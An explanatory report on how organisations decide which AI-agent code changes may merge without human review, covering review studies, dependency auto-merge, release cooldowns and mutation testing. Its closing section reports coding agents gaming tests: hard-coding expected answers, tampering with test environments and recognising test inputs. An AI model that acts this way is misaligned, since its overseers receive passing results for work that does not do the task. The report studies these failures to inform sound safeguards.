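# Letting AI agents merge code without human review: how organisations decide which changes qualify

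## How a code change is reviewed, tested and released

In code review, an engineer other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared codebase. Most software organisations require this. AI coding agents are programs built on large language models that can read a codebase, edit its files, run its tests and submit the result. They have made the requirement harder to keep because they produce changes faster than people can read them. During 2025 and 2026, some companies began to let software approve certain changes in place of a human reviewer (automatic approval). The software approves only eligible changes, which the organisation's rules allow to merge, or enter the shared main version of the code, without human review. Those rules rely on tools and processes that mostly predate the agents.

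### From proposal to release

An author, human or agent, edits a separate copy of the code and submits the changes with a description. GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, calls this proposal a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. Submitting a change starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds the code and runs tests and other checks. If a check fails, the author normally has to fix the change and try again.

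CI can catch only the faults its tests check for. Engineers commonly track test coverage, the share of code lines or branches that run during the tests, but a test can run a line without checking that its result is correct. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect faults by planting small, deliberate ones in the code and calculating the share that cause a test to fail.

A colleague reads the edits, comments on particular lines, and either approves the change or asks for another version. Every change to a protected path, which might hold the code for logins or payments, needs a named person's approval. In a busy codebase, approved changes then enter a merge queue, because two changes that pass their tests separately can still break the program together, for instance when one renames a function that the other calls. The queue tests each change on top of those ahead of it and merges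 it only if the combination works.

Merged code reaches users when the organisation releases it. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe a typical sequence at the company: peer review, automated tests, then a staged rollout, in which a small share of users or machines gets the new version first and the rest get it if measurements stay normal. Engineers keep watching logs after the rollout so they can reverse a bad release quickly. They may reinstall the previous version, merge a second change that undoes the first (a revert), or turn off a feature flag, which is a switch that controls new behaviour without a new release. Two measures of safety after release are the revert rate, which is the share of merged changes that someone later undoes, and the number of incidents, which are failures in the live system serious enough to be formally recorded.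 Neither measure includes faults that nobody notices or that an engineer quietly repairs with a further change.

### The two jobs of review

Developers and managers at Microsoft gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but review comments concerned defects less often than they expected, according to *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013). The study combined observation, interviews and surveys with a manual classification of hundreds of review comments. It found that reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept teams aware of one another's work and turned up alternative solutions. The survey of earlier work in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) similarly reports that roughly 75% of review comments concern maintainability, such as naming, structure and readability.

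The share of review comments that are about bugs may be low because most changes contain none, so a better measure of reviewers' skill is the share of existing bugs they find. Formal inspections at IBM, which were much slower than review today, found 82% of a product's known defects, according to older research cited in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). Modern review does less well. In an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed small Java and Python programs containing planted problems, and the median review written from scratch found half of them. Developers who first received a review by ChatGPT also found a median of half. ChatGPT had flagged 42% of the problems on average, and the developers added little to its list because they concentrated on the lines it had marked. Models have improved greatly since,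 so the 42% is out of date, but developers may still concentrate on the lines a model marks.

Code review often misses bugs, but it still seems to help. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes one study in which 54–56% of reviews missed bugs, and another in which unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. The second comparison is observational, so the unreviewed changes may have differed in other ways.

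People disagree about whether software can take over both jobs of code review, finding defects and spreading knowledge. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that it can, because agents detect defects without tiring and can write an explanation of each change as it merges, while a human who approves agent code because it looks right and the tests pass provides no real assurance. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally accountable, and concedes that teams would lose informal conversation that spreads unwritten knowledge. That loss matters because a written explanation spreads knowledge only if somebody reads it, and without mandatory review nobody has to. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who did not reject AI-written changes as such but wanted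 validation beyond CI and an identifiable person who would own the code after the merge.

### Why mandatory review came under strain

Meta reports that the lines of code in each change its engineers merged grew by 105.9% in a year, but the most useful measurements come from outside the companies that built the automation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. By April 2026 the volume of changes was 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers was 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to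 21%, while silent approvals held steady at about half. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merge, after adjustment for author, month and size.

Quality did not visibly collapse, as reverts stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of changes. However, He et al. warn that reverts miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. Because there were many more changes, a steady revert rate also means more reverts in total.

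Where people still review changes, they may also look less closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written changes in public repositories (a repository stores a project's code and its history). Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Inline comments fell by 22% from reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. Better code from the agents could explain the higher approval rate, and the study did not measure code quality directly. But approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same months, and the reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to be those whose comments dropped most. Habit under a growing backlog fits this pattern at least as well. In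 the open-source AI research projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human comments per thousand changed lines fell both for changes with traceable AI use, to 36% of their early-2024 level by June 2026, and for other changes, to 46%.

When an organisation stops requiring review for some changes, it often loses a quick approval with no comment, which is much less useful than the careful reading its written policy is based on.

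### How often agent-written changes already merge unreviewed

Published estimates of the share of merged agent changes that had no human review range from about an eighth to well over half, largely because researchers count different things. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced 2,860 public GitHub repositories with both agent-written and human-written changes. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent changes had no human review. By February 2026 the share was roughly 12%, slightly below the 14% or so for human changes. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) gives 44.3% for a small sample of 230 agent changes merged in May and early June 2026.

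Much of the gap between 12% and 44% probably comes from how the two studies define human review. Agarwal and colleagues count any human in the review thread, including the developer who set the agent to work, while Amplifying counts only a reviewer who is not the author. In the average project in Agarwal's data, over the whole period, 34.5% of agent changes had no human review and another 40.1% had only the author's, so about three-quarters merged without review by a second person. The equivalent figure for human changes is 52%. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of Rochester Institute of Technology found a similar pattern in 25,264 agent changes from mid-2025, as reported in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. In 78.9% of them, a single developer did the reviewing, correcting and merging.

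Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review of any kind on 61% of 33,596 agent changes, merged or not. In repositories that also had human-written changes, 29% of agent changes and 35% of human changes had no recorded review. When changes reviewed only by AI tools are included, about 70% of each group had no human reviewer.

Even without a written rule, maintainers have skipped review more often for changes that seemed less risky. In projects that merged some agent changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that maintainers skipped it for 69% of changes to tests, 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of bug fixes.

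All of these samples come from public repositories. They leave out private company code, reviews held in meetings or chats, and agents that work under a developer's own account without leaving a trace. Most also exclude projects with few followers. For private code, He and colleagues studied a company where 32% of changes had no human review by the end, and Faros AI reported that merges with no review rose 31.3% as teams moved from low to high AI use. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) repeats the Faros figure but warns that the firm sells into this market. None of these counts shows how many of the unreviewed changes did damage.

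### The reasoning behind eligibility

The case for letting a change merge unreviewed rests on an estimate of expected harm, the product of three quantities:

expected harm = chance of a fault × chance that the checks miss it × damage done before someone undoes it

The damage from faulty code changes depends on how many get past the automated checks, how many users each one affects, and for how long. If 2% of 1,000 changes are faulty and the checks catch 80% of those, 16 never merge and 4 reach users. In a service with 100,000 users, four faults that each affect everyone for an hour cause 24 million user-minutes of disruption. If each fault instead reaches 1% of users and engineers reverse it within ten minutes, the total is at most 40,000 user-minutes.

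| Safeguard | Factor it lowers | How it does so |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting only kinds of change with a good record | Chance of a fault | At a 1% fault rate, 2 faults reach users instead of 4 |
| Risk classifier (a model or set of rules that labels changes by likely harm) | Chance of a fault | Sends the changes most likely to fail to a person |
| Tests and AI review | Chance that the checks miss it | Catching 90% instead of 80% also leaves 2 |
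| Mutation testing | Chance that the checks miss it | Exposes tests that would pass on faulty code, so that engineers can strengthen them |
| Protected paths | Damage | Keep the files where a fault costs most out of the automatic route |
| Staged rollout | Damage | Fewer users meet the fault |
| Feature flags and fast reversal | Damage | Users meet it for less time |

A staged rollout limits damage only if the fault shows up in the measurements. If monitoring misses just one of the four faults, and that one reaches all users for an hour, the total rises from 40,000 user-minutes to about 6 million. A security hole, or an error that slowly corrupts stored data, could go unnoticed for far longer. The miss rates of several checks also can't simply be multiplied together, because the checks may miss the same faults. Osmani makes this objection to chains of AI models that write, review and judge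 code, since models from one family tend to share blind spots. The number of faults also grows with the number of changes. At the same rates, 3,000 changes send 12 faults to users.

The formula includes human review as one more check. Suppose a reviewer would catch half of the four faults that the software misses, the same proportion as in the experiment with planted problems. At 15 minutes a change, review takes 250 hours and stops two faults. That much time is hard to justify for a tool that a few colleagues use but easy to justify for a payment system, so the decision depends heavily on blast radius, the number of users, systems or records that a faulty change could affect. The calculation almost entirely omits the second purpose of review, which is to spread knowledge of the code. Lost knowledge enters only indirectly, as the extra damage done when the engineer on call has never seen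 the code that failed and takes longer to repair it.

### Merging is not releasing, and a repository is not a change

A change merged without review may still be reviewed before it reaches users. Some organisations release every merge automatically within minutes, so merging and releasing are practically one step. Others release on a schedule after a person signs off, or merge new code behind a feature flag that stays off. In those organisations, a fault in a merged change can still disrupt colleagues who build on the main version, but users have further protection. A reviewer can also read a change after it merges. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) summarises a framework by Hartwig Grabowski that requires human review before merge for changes to public interfaces and core guarantees, allows later review for additions, and requires none for internal refactorings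 that are easy to reverse.

Organisations can decide eligibility at two levels, the repository and the individual change. Buenahora, whose employer Cortex sells tools for tracking engineering standards, suggests sorting repositories by how long the code will live and how much depends on it. An experiment would get light or automated review, and a core service would get mandatory human review. At the level of the change, the software company Tealium labels any change that exceeds 1,000 lines, touches a file without tests or alters a database's structure. A repository's classification mostly reflects the quality of its tests and the damage a failure there could do, while the rules for a change try to pick out edits that are easy to undo or unlikely to be wrong. Checking only the repository would let an agent restructure the database of an approved internal tool without human review, while checking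 only the change might let through a three-line edit to the code that authorises payments.

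## Automatic dependency updates and test coverage

Before coding agents existed, many teams merged updates to third-party packages without review. A program usually relies on tens to thousands of packages that other people write, called its dependencies, which it gets from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. When a new version of a package comes out, every project that uses it has to raise a version number, run its tests and merge the result. Teams often put this off, even though old versions can contain known security holes. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which 81.5% of 4,600 Java projects still had outdated dependencies.

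### From update bots to automatic merging

Greenkeeper, an early bot for npm packages, opened a change for CI to test whenever a dependency had a new version. In a 2017 study that He, He and colleagues summarise, projects with Greenkeeper updated dependencies 1.6 times as often as others but merged only 32% of its changes. Developers grew suspicious once an update had broken their code, and many ignored the bot because it sent so many changes. Two of its successors, Renovate and Dependabot, appeared in 2017, and GitHub bought Dependabot in 2019. Dependabot shows a compatibility score with some updates, which is the share of other projects' CI runs that passed after the same update, but too few updates had scores to reassure developers. Dependabot also sent many changes, with a median of 204 per project in under two years across 1,823 projects.

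Automatic merging removed the last manual step in dependency updates. In a support reply reposted as *No Auto Merge* (2021), GitHub ruled out building the feature into Dependabot for the foreseeable future because automatic merging could spread a malicious package quickly. Developers wrote their own scripts, and GitHub now publishes examples, including one that approves Dependabot's changes and one that merges patch updates to a chosen package once the required checks pass.

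Renovate has automatic merging built in. It waits for the tests to pass, brings the change up to date with the main branch and merges one change at a time. If a repository requires an approving review, helper apps on GitHub supply it. By default, Renovate assigns human reviewers to these changes only if a test fails, and in one mode it opens a pull request only then.

It is hard to say how many updates merge this way. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot. Its figures imply that about 14% of them turned on GitHub's own automatic merging for at least one Dependabot change between July 2025 and April 2026. It also cites an older estimate that 8.17% of Dependabot's changes merge through other tools. The first figure excludes merges through other tools,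 and the second excludes merges through GitHub's own feature.

### Which updates qualify

Most rules start from the version number. Under semantic versioning, a widely used convention, a number such as 4.2.1 gives the major, minor and patch version. Authors raise the patch number for a fix, the minor number for a compatible addition and the major number for a change that may break code that relies on the package.

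The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* bases the choice of automerge setting on a team's confidence in its CI. Teams with low confidence can use the "gentle" setting, which merges patch updates and a few housekeeping changes. The "moderate" setting also merges minor updates and has been the default since August 2026. *Dependabot with auto-merge*, from the application platform Nais, describes a similar rule. Minor and patch updates merge automatically, and major ones wait for a person unless they update components of GitHub's build system.

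Renovate's maintainers also consider what a package does. They suggest starting by automatically merging lock file refreshes (a lock file records the exact version of every installed package) and updates to development tools such as style checkers and test runners, which end users never run. They advise against automatically merging updates to packages numbered below 1.0, because the version-numbering convention lets those break compatibility at any time. For packages that run in the live product, they want good test coverage. For example, they say a service with 100% coverage can automatically merge updates to Express, a JavaScript web framework.

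However, a minor or patch version number is only the package author's promise that the update won't break existing code. Tanaka and colleagues cite two studies that found breaking changes in minor and patch releases of Java packages. The rules therefore depend on the project's own tests to detect breaking updates.

Some organisations object to automatic merging regardless of test results. The Office of the Public Guardian, a British government agency, advises its teams against it because nobody is then responsible for the merge and it might happen on a bank holiday or out of hours. The practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed had a similar concern about AI-written changes.

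### What a coverage figure measures

Line and branch coverage can differ for the same tests because branch coverage counts how many of the possible outcomes of each decision in the code are tested. For example, a function might add a £5 delivery charge to orders under £50. One test with a £30 order runs every line, so line coverage is 100%, but branch coverage is 50% because no test tries an order without the charge. A second test with a £60 order brings branch coverage to 100%. If someone then mistakenly changes the rule so that orders of exactly £50 are also charged, both tests still pass. If the tests call the function without checking the total, coverage is still 100%, but they will pass after almost any change that doesn't crash the program.

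Many teams set a test coverage threshold and have CI reject changes that fall below it. A threshold of 80% of lines still allows up to a fifth of the lines to go untested, and the tests cannot catch faults in those lines. For the rest, coverage shows only that the lines ran during testing. An important file can also have no tests at all even when overall coverage meets the threshold.

Coverage tools also usually count only the project's own lines, not those of its dependencies. A line that calls a package counts as covered even if the test runs only a tenth of the package code that the project needs in production. The tests for the service with 100% coverage in the Renovate example may therefore run very little of Express's code.

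### How much dependency code the tests reach

In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) studied 521 open-source Java projects with tests. They analysed the compiled code to list every dependency function that a project could call, then ran its tests and recorded which of those functions ran. The median project had 7 direct dependencies, which its own code calls, and 16 indirect ones, which other dependencies bring in.

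They next measured how well the tests detected faults. In 262 of the projects, they generated 1,122,420 artificial updates, each with a simple fault planted in a dependency, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. For comparison, they built Uppdatera, a tool that compares a dependency's old and new source code and flags the update if the project can reach any function that changed. It doesn't run any tests.

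| Measure | Direct dependencies | Indirect dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency functions that the tests ran | median 58%, mean 55% | median 21%, mean 26% (direct and indirect together) |
| Planted faults that the tests caught | median 51%, mean 47% | median 36%, mean 35% |
| Planted faults that Uppdatera caught | median 97%, mean 74% | median 88%, mean 64% |

The researchers planted faults only in functions that the tests already ran, so the second row overstates how many faults the tests would catch across all the functions a project uses. Multiplying the means for direct dependencies (55% × 47%) suggests that tests would catch roughly a quarter of simple faults spread evenly across those functions. This estimate is crude because the means come from different sets of projects and the list of possible calls includes some that never happen in practice. Results also varied widely between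 projects. In a quarter of them, tests caught at least 80% of the faults in direct dependencies, while in 67 of the 521, tests ran less than a tenth of the dependency functions the project could call. Because of this variation, a merge rule that is reasonable for some of these projects would be reckless for others.

Planted faults are simpler than real ones, so Hejderup and Gousios also examined 22 real Dependabot updates by hand in April 2020. They judged 15 safe and 4 unsafe, and the other 3 were for packages the project didn't use. Three of the four unsafe updates passed the projects' tests. Uppdatera flagged all four, but it also flagged 7 of the 15 safe ones. At that rate, a team that relied on it would send nearly half of its safe updates to a person for review. Four unsafe updates is a very small sample, and maintainers confirmed only one of them. That update, to the respected and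 heavily used package commons-lang3, changed how the package scores the similarity of two pieces of text and would have broken the project's logic.

### Whether coverage predicts the faults caught

In 2014 Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes studied large Java programs and found that test suites with higher coverage caught more planted faults, but mostly because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the link between coverage and faults caught was much weaker. Many engineers took this as a reason not to use coverage as a target.

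People wrote those tests, but agents now write many tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the analysis with 101,123 tests written by 11 language models that have all since been superseded. The tests were for 318 Java functions with known real bugs. A test suite counted as catching a bug if at least one of its tests failed on the buggy version of the function and passed on the repaired one.

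The number of tests mattered little this time. Models whose tests had higher branch coverage also tended to catch more planted faults, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Among test suites written by the same model, however, the correlation between coverage and real bugs caught was typically below 0.2. Coverage was not a reliable guide when the model wrote its tests from the buggy version, probably because a model working from faulty code often writes tests that treat the faulty behaviour as correct. Dependency updates are easier, since the tests only have to detect a change in behaviour from a version that already works.

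The results are similar in Python. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), coverage was close to 100% almost everywhere, but the share of planted faults caught varied widely. The correlation between the two was 0.11 for line coverage and 0.10 for branch coverage. Longer test suites tended to catch a smaller share. A coverage threshold still helps find code that has no tests. But an agent can reach almost any threshold, so a team that raises it from 80% to 95% learns little about how many more faults its tests will catch.

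### A malicious release that passes the tests

On 17 November 2026, attackers published version 1.26.1 of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a Python toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that the release installed the genuine version 1.26.0 alongside its own code, so the framework behaved normally. The added code ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never loaded the framework, and collected passwords and access tokens for cloud services, GitHub and OpenAI.

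Suppose a project merges patch updates automatically when CI passes, and its bot checked for new versions soon after the malicious release came out. The version had gone from 1.26.0 to 1.26.1, so it qualified as a patch update. The bot opened a change that altered little more than a version number. CI installed the new release on a build machine and started Python to run the tests, and the malicious code ran before the first test did. The tests then passed because the framework still worked. They would have passed even with 100% coverage of the framework's own code, because they check the program's answers and not what else happens on the machine. The bot merged the change, and the project's next release took the malicious code to the live servers.

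A required human review would have prevented only the last step. CI would already have run the malicious code by the time a reviewer opened the change, and the reviewer would have seen the new version number but not the new code. Limiting what the build machine can reach helps more. GitHub keeps a separate store of secrets for the CI runs that Dependabot starts, so a team can reduce what malicious code could steal by putting few secrets in that store.

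In other attacks in the same weeks, the malicious code also ran before any test could. A malicious npm release of Tensorlake's developer kit on 8 October ran during installation, according to *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes a release of LiteLLM, a Python package for working with AI models, that ran whenever Python started. The attacker used one engineer's GitHub account to trigger that release and another's to approve it, so the publisher's approval step did not stop it either.

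### Waiting before adopting a release

PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 of the Agent Framework after 31 minutes and removed the attackers' second version after about eight. Researchers detected the Tensorlake release about 11 minutes after publication, and the LiteLLM release was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. A bot that ignored releases until they were three days old would not have proposed any of them.

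This rule is called a minimum release age, or cooldown. Renovate introduced it in 2019 because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break the builds of projects that had already adopted it. Its use against attacks spread later, in 2025 and 2026. Dependabot gained the option in July 2025, and by the end of April 2026 Tanaka and colleagues found it in 135 of their 1,462 repositories, most often set to seven days. GitHub made three days Dependabot's default in July 2026 (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases that choice partly on a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, most of which a cooldown could have filtered out. Neither three days nor seven has been shown to be the best setting.

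The bot has to get the publication time from the registry, because an attacker who could set the date could make a new release look old. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* explains that the bot tracks the age of each version separately, so frequent releases don't hold up older ones. Both bots exempt security updates from the waiting period, since leaving a known vulnerability open for three days may be riskier than installing a fix that has a small chance of being malicious.

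The age limit does not always cover indirect dependencies, because the package manager, the program that installs packages, chooses their versions. The clearest case is a lock file refresh, which Renovate's maintainers consider probably the safest update to merge automatically. Renovate passes the age limit to npm when it rebuilds a lock file, but teams using other package managers may have to set the limit in the package manager as well.

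Waiting works only if somebody finds the problem before the wait ends. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainer or compromised build systems. Some malicious packages also remain available for much longer than three days. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that began in August 2023 and used eight npm packages.

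Waiting also does not catch a fault that harms only one project. The commons-lang3 update could have stayed on the registry for months, because the new scores were a problem only for programs that relied on the old ones. A company's own code has no outside users to find faults during a wait, so the closest equivalent for an agent's changes to that code is a staged rollout.

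## Mutation testing at Google and Meta

Tests can replace a reviewer only if they fail when the code is wrong. Mutation testing checks this directly by adding faults to the code and seeing whether the tests fail, whereas coverage is a poor guide. Researchers have studied mutation testing since the 1970s, as *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) notes, but most companies didn't use it because it needs so much computing.

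### A mutation run, step by step

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off totals of 100 or more, and two tests cover the discount function. One checks that a total of 50 stays at 50, and the other that 150 becomes 135. Together they run every line and both outcomes of the decision, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. A mutation tool changes the comparison "at least 100", runs the tests, then restores the original and tries another change. Each altered version is called a mutant. The tests kill a mutant if any of them fails on it, and otherwise the mutant survives.

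| Rule for giving the discount | Price for 50 | Price for 150 | Price for 100 | Result with tests at 50 and 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 (original) | 50 | 135 | 90 | Both tests pass |
| More than 100 | 50 | 135 | 100 | Survives |
| Less than 100 | 45 | 150 | 100 | Killed |
| At most 100 | 45 | 150 | 90 | Killed |
| Always | 45 | 135 | 90 | Killed |
| Never | 50 | 150 | 100 | Killed |

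The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, here four out of five, or 80%. The "more than 100" mutant survives because it changes the price only when the total is exactly 100, and neither test covers that total. Adding a test that expects 100 to become 90 kills this mutant and raises the score to 100%.

Some mutants survive because no test could kill them. Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers, and a mutant changes its check from "more than" to "at least". The function still gives the same results, because the two checks differ only when the numbers are equal, and then either number is the right answer. Such a mutant is equivalent to the original program. Tools that plant faults by fixed rules typically produce 10% to 15% equivalent mutants, according to *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025). No procedure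 can identify all of them, so even perfect tests may score below 100%.

The other difficulty is computing time, because every mutant needs its own test run. A module with 2,000 mutants and tests that take 30 seconds needs nearly 17 hours if the tests run one after another. Trail of Bits, a security firm that builds mutation tools, mentions runs of 24 hours in *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026). *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) lists the computation required and the difficulty of fitting mutation testing into developers' work among the main obstacles to industrial use.

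### Google: surviving mutants as review comments

Google has about two billion lines of code and runs more than 500 million tests a day, so mutating everything was impractical. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that mutates only the lines a developer has just changed. When the change goes to review, the system skips any changed lines that the tests don't run, because no test would catch a fault there. It makes at most one mutant per line, for example by swapping a comparison or deleting a statement, and runs only the tests that cover that line.

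The author and the reviewers then see a random selection of the surviving mutants as comments on the code, up to seven times the number of files in the change. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to make the author deal with a mutant. Otherwise, the change can merge even if no test catches the mutant.

At first, developers judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be unproductive. One such mutant changed the initial capacity of a Java list from 64 to 16. A test could detect the change, but it would check an internal detail and fail whenever someone adjusted it. Developers could mark a mutant "Not useful", and engineers used this feedback to write more than a hundred rules that skip code such as logging statements. The share judged productive rose to 89%. By 2021 more than 24,000 developers had used the system, which had shown them about 2 million of the nearly 17 million mutants it generated.

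Google does not calculate a mutation score. The team judged that keeping one up to date for the whole codebase would take too many resources, and it found no way to present the score that developers could act on. Developers can see what to test from a surviving mutant at a particular line, but not from a project score of 74%.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), by the same researchers, measured the effects by comparing 662,584 changes for which the system made mutants with 8.8 million changes from projects that used only coverage. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more they edited its tests in later changes (a rank correlation of 0.9). With coverage alone, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction. New mutants in those files also became less likely to survive, so the added tests caught faults beyond the ones that had prompted them.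 However, teams chose whether to join, and those that did may already have cared more about testing.

The researchers also asked whether mutants resemble real bugs. They took 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google engineers had fixed, generated every mutant their tool could make on the affected lines, and ran the tests from before and after each fix. For 1,043 of the bugs (70%), at least one mutant passed the old tests but failed the tests that came with the fix. A developer who had seen that mutant when introducing the bug might have written the missing test. So 70% is an upper limit on the bugs the system could have prevented, since some developers would have ignored the mutant and the live system shows only a sample of mutants.

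The researchers then examined 50 of the other 459 bugs by hand. A better set of mutants might have matched 27 of them. No obvious kind of mutant corresponded to the remaining 23, which included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in the specification. For example, if the shop had meant the discount to start at 200, no mutant of the existing rule would reveal the mistake.

All of this evidence comes from changes that people reviewed. Petrović and colleagues rely on reviewers to reject poor tests that exist only to kill a mutant, and on code authors to refuse mutants that aren't worth a test. Both checks are missing when an agent is told to kill every mutant and nobody reviews its changes.

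### Meta: a language model that plants the faults

Facebook, as Meta was then called, also tried showing mutants in code review. Its tool, Mutation Monkey, used a partly automated process to learn which faults were worth planting, whereas Google relied on hand-written rules. Meta's later system, Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH), uses a language model to write both the faults and the tests, so engineers see only the tests.

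ACH starts from a written description of a concern, such as an earlier privacy bug. The model, Llama 3.1 70B in the 2024 trial, writes a mutant, which is a version of a class (a unit of code) that contains a similar bug. The system discards the mutant if it doesn't build or if an existing test catches it. The system then prompts the model to judge whether the mutant behaves differently from the original, and prompts it again for a test that fails on the mutant and passes on the original. The system runs the new test to confirm this, so engineers don't have to assume that the model's test works.

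Foster and colleagues ran ACH on 10,795 Android classes from seven Meta platforms, including WhatsApp and Instagram, between October and December 2024. The model produced 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests. The equivalence check kept 4,660 of them, and ACH wrote 571 tests that killed a mutant no existing test could. Of those tests, 277 covered no new lines, so a team that chose tests by added coverage would have discarded almost half.

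Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. WhatsApp's engineers accepted 56% and Messenger's about 90%, a difference that may reflect team habits more than test quality. The reviewers considered only 36% of the tests relevant to privacy, the stated aim, but often accepted others because they covered an awkward case or untested code.

The model was less reliable at spotting equivalent mutants. The researchers labelled 381 mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent. Of the mutants the model called equivalent or was unsure about, 79% were equivalent (its precision), but it found only 47% of all the equivalent mutants (its recall). Many of those it missed differed from the original only by an added comment describing a bug that wasn't there, which misled the model. After a simple program removed added comments and discarded mutants whose code was then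 identical to the original, precision rose to 95% and recall to 96%. These figures depend on how obvious ACH's mutants are. Rule-based mutants, such as one that swaps "more than" for "at least", can be much harder to judge.

ACH and Google's system strengthen tests against future mistakes, while Meta's newer system looks for a fault in the change an engineer has just submitted. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it runs overnight on changes that a risk model has flagged. A language model reads the change with its title and summary, infers what the engineer intended and lists ways the change could go wrong. It plants each of these faults in the old code to make a mutant and writes tests that pass on the old code but fail on the mutant. The system then runs these tests on the submitted change. If one fails, the change may contain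 the fault that test was written to catch.

This method produced a failing test for 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% when ACH wrote tests without seeing the change. A test can also fail because the engineer meant to change the behaviour, so other models and rules filter the failures before anyone sees them. Over six weeks in autumn 2025, the team asked 41 engineers whether the change in behaviour was deliberate. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Each false alarm took the engineer a few minutes to dismiss. Because there were about four false alarms for every real bug, a failing test is a good reason to ask a person about the change, but not to block the merge.

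### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

Suppose an agent adding the discount misreads "100 or more" as "more than 100". It writes the wrong comparison and a test that expects a total of 100 to stay at 100. Every test passes and coverage is full. If a mutation tool changes the comparison to the correct rule, "at least 100", the agent's test fails and kills the mutant. The mutation score can be 100% while customers who spend exactly 100 pay too much. A mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes to the code's current behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour is right. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about their own data. Mutation testing starts from tests that pass, so it excludes tests that would expose a bug already in the code.

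Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often this happens. They had five language models solve programming tasks from three standard collections and kept only faulty solutions, preferring those whose faults were hard to expose. The same models then wrote tests. Tests written in the session that had produced the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone caught 25%. Coverage was between 95% and 99% either way, and telling the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap. Models that saw both the description and the code did only slightly better than those that saw only the code.

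Most of these models were small and cheap, and stronger models write fewer faulty solutions. However, *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that the models that wrote the most useful tests when given correct code also tended to write the most tests confirming a bug when given faulty code (a correlation of 0.90). A better model therefore does not necessarily judge the code it is given more independently.

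Besides misunderstanding tasks, agents sometimes find ways to pass the tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents a specification and visible tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests. The agents passed the visible tests almost uniformly, but the hidden tests revealed features that didn't work together. Some agents had stored the expected answers in a lookup table instead of writing a working program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes similar behaviour in software repair tasks, including tampering with the test environment and writing code that recognises a test's sample input. In a repair to Carbon, a date library, an agent based its fix on a configuration it had seen in the visible tests.

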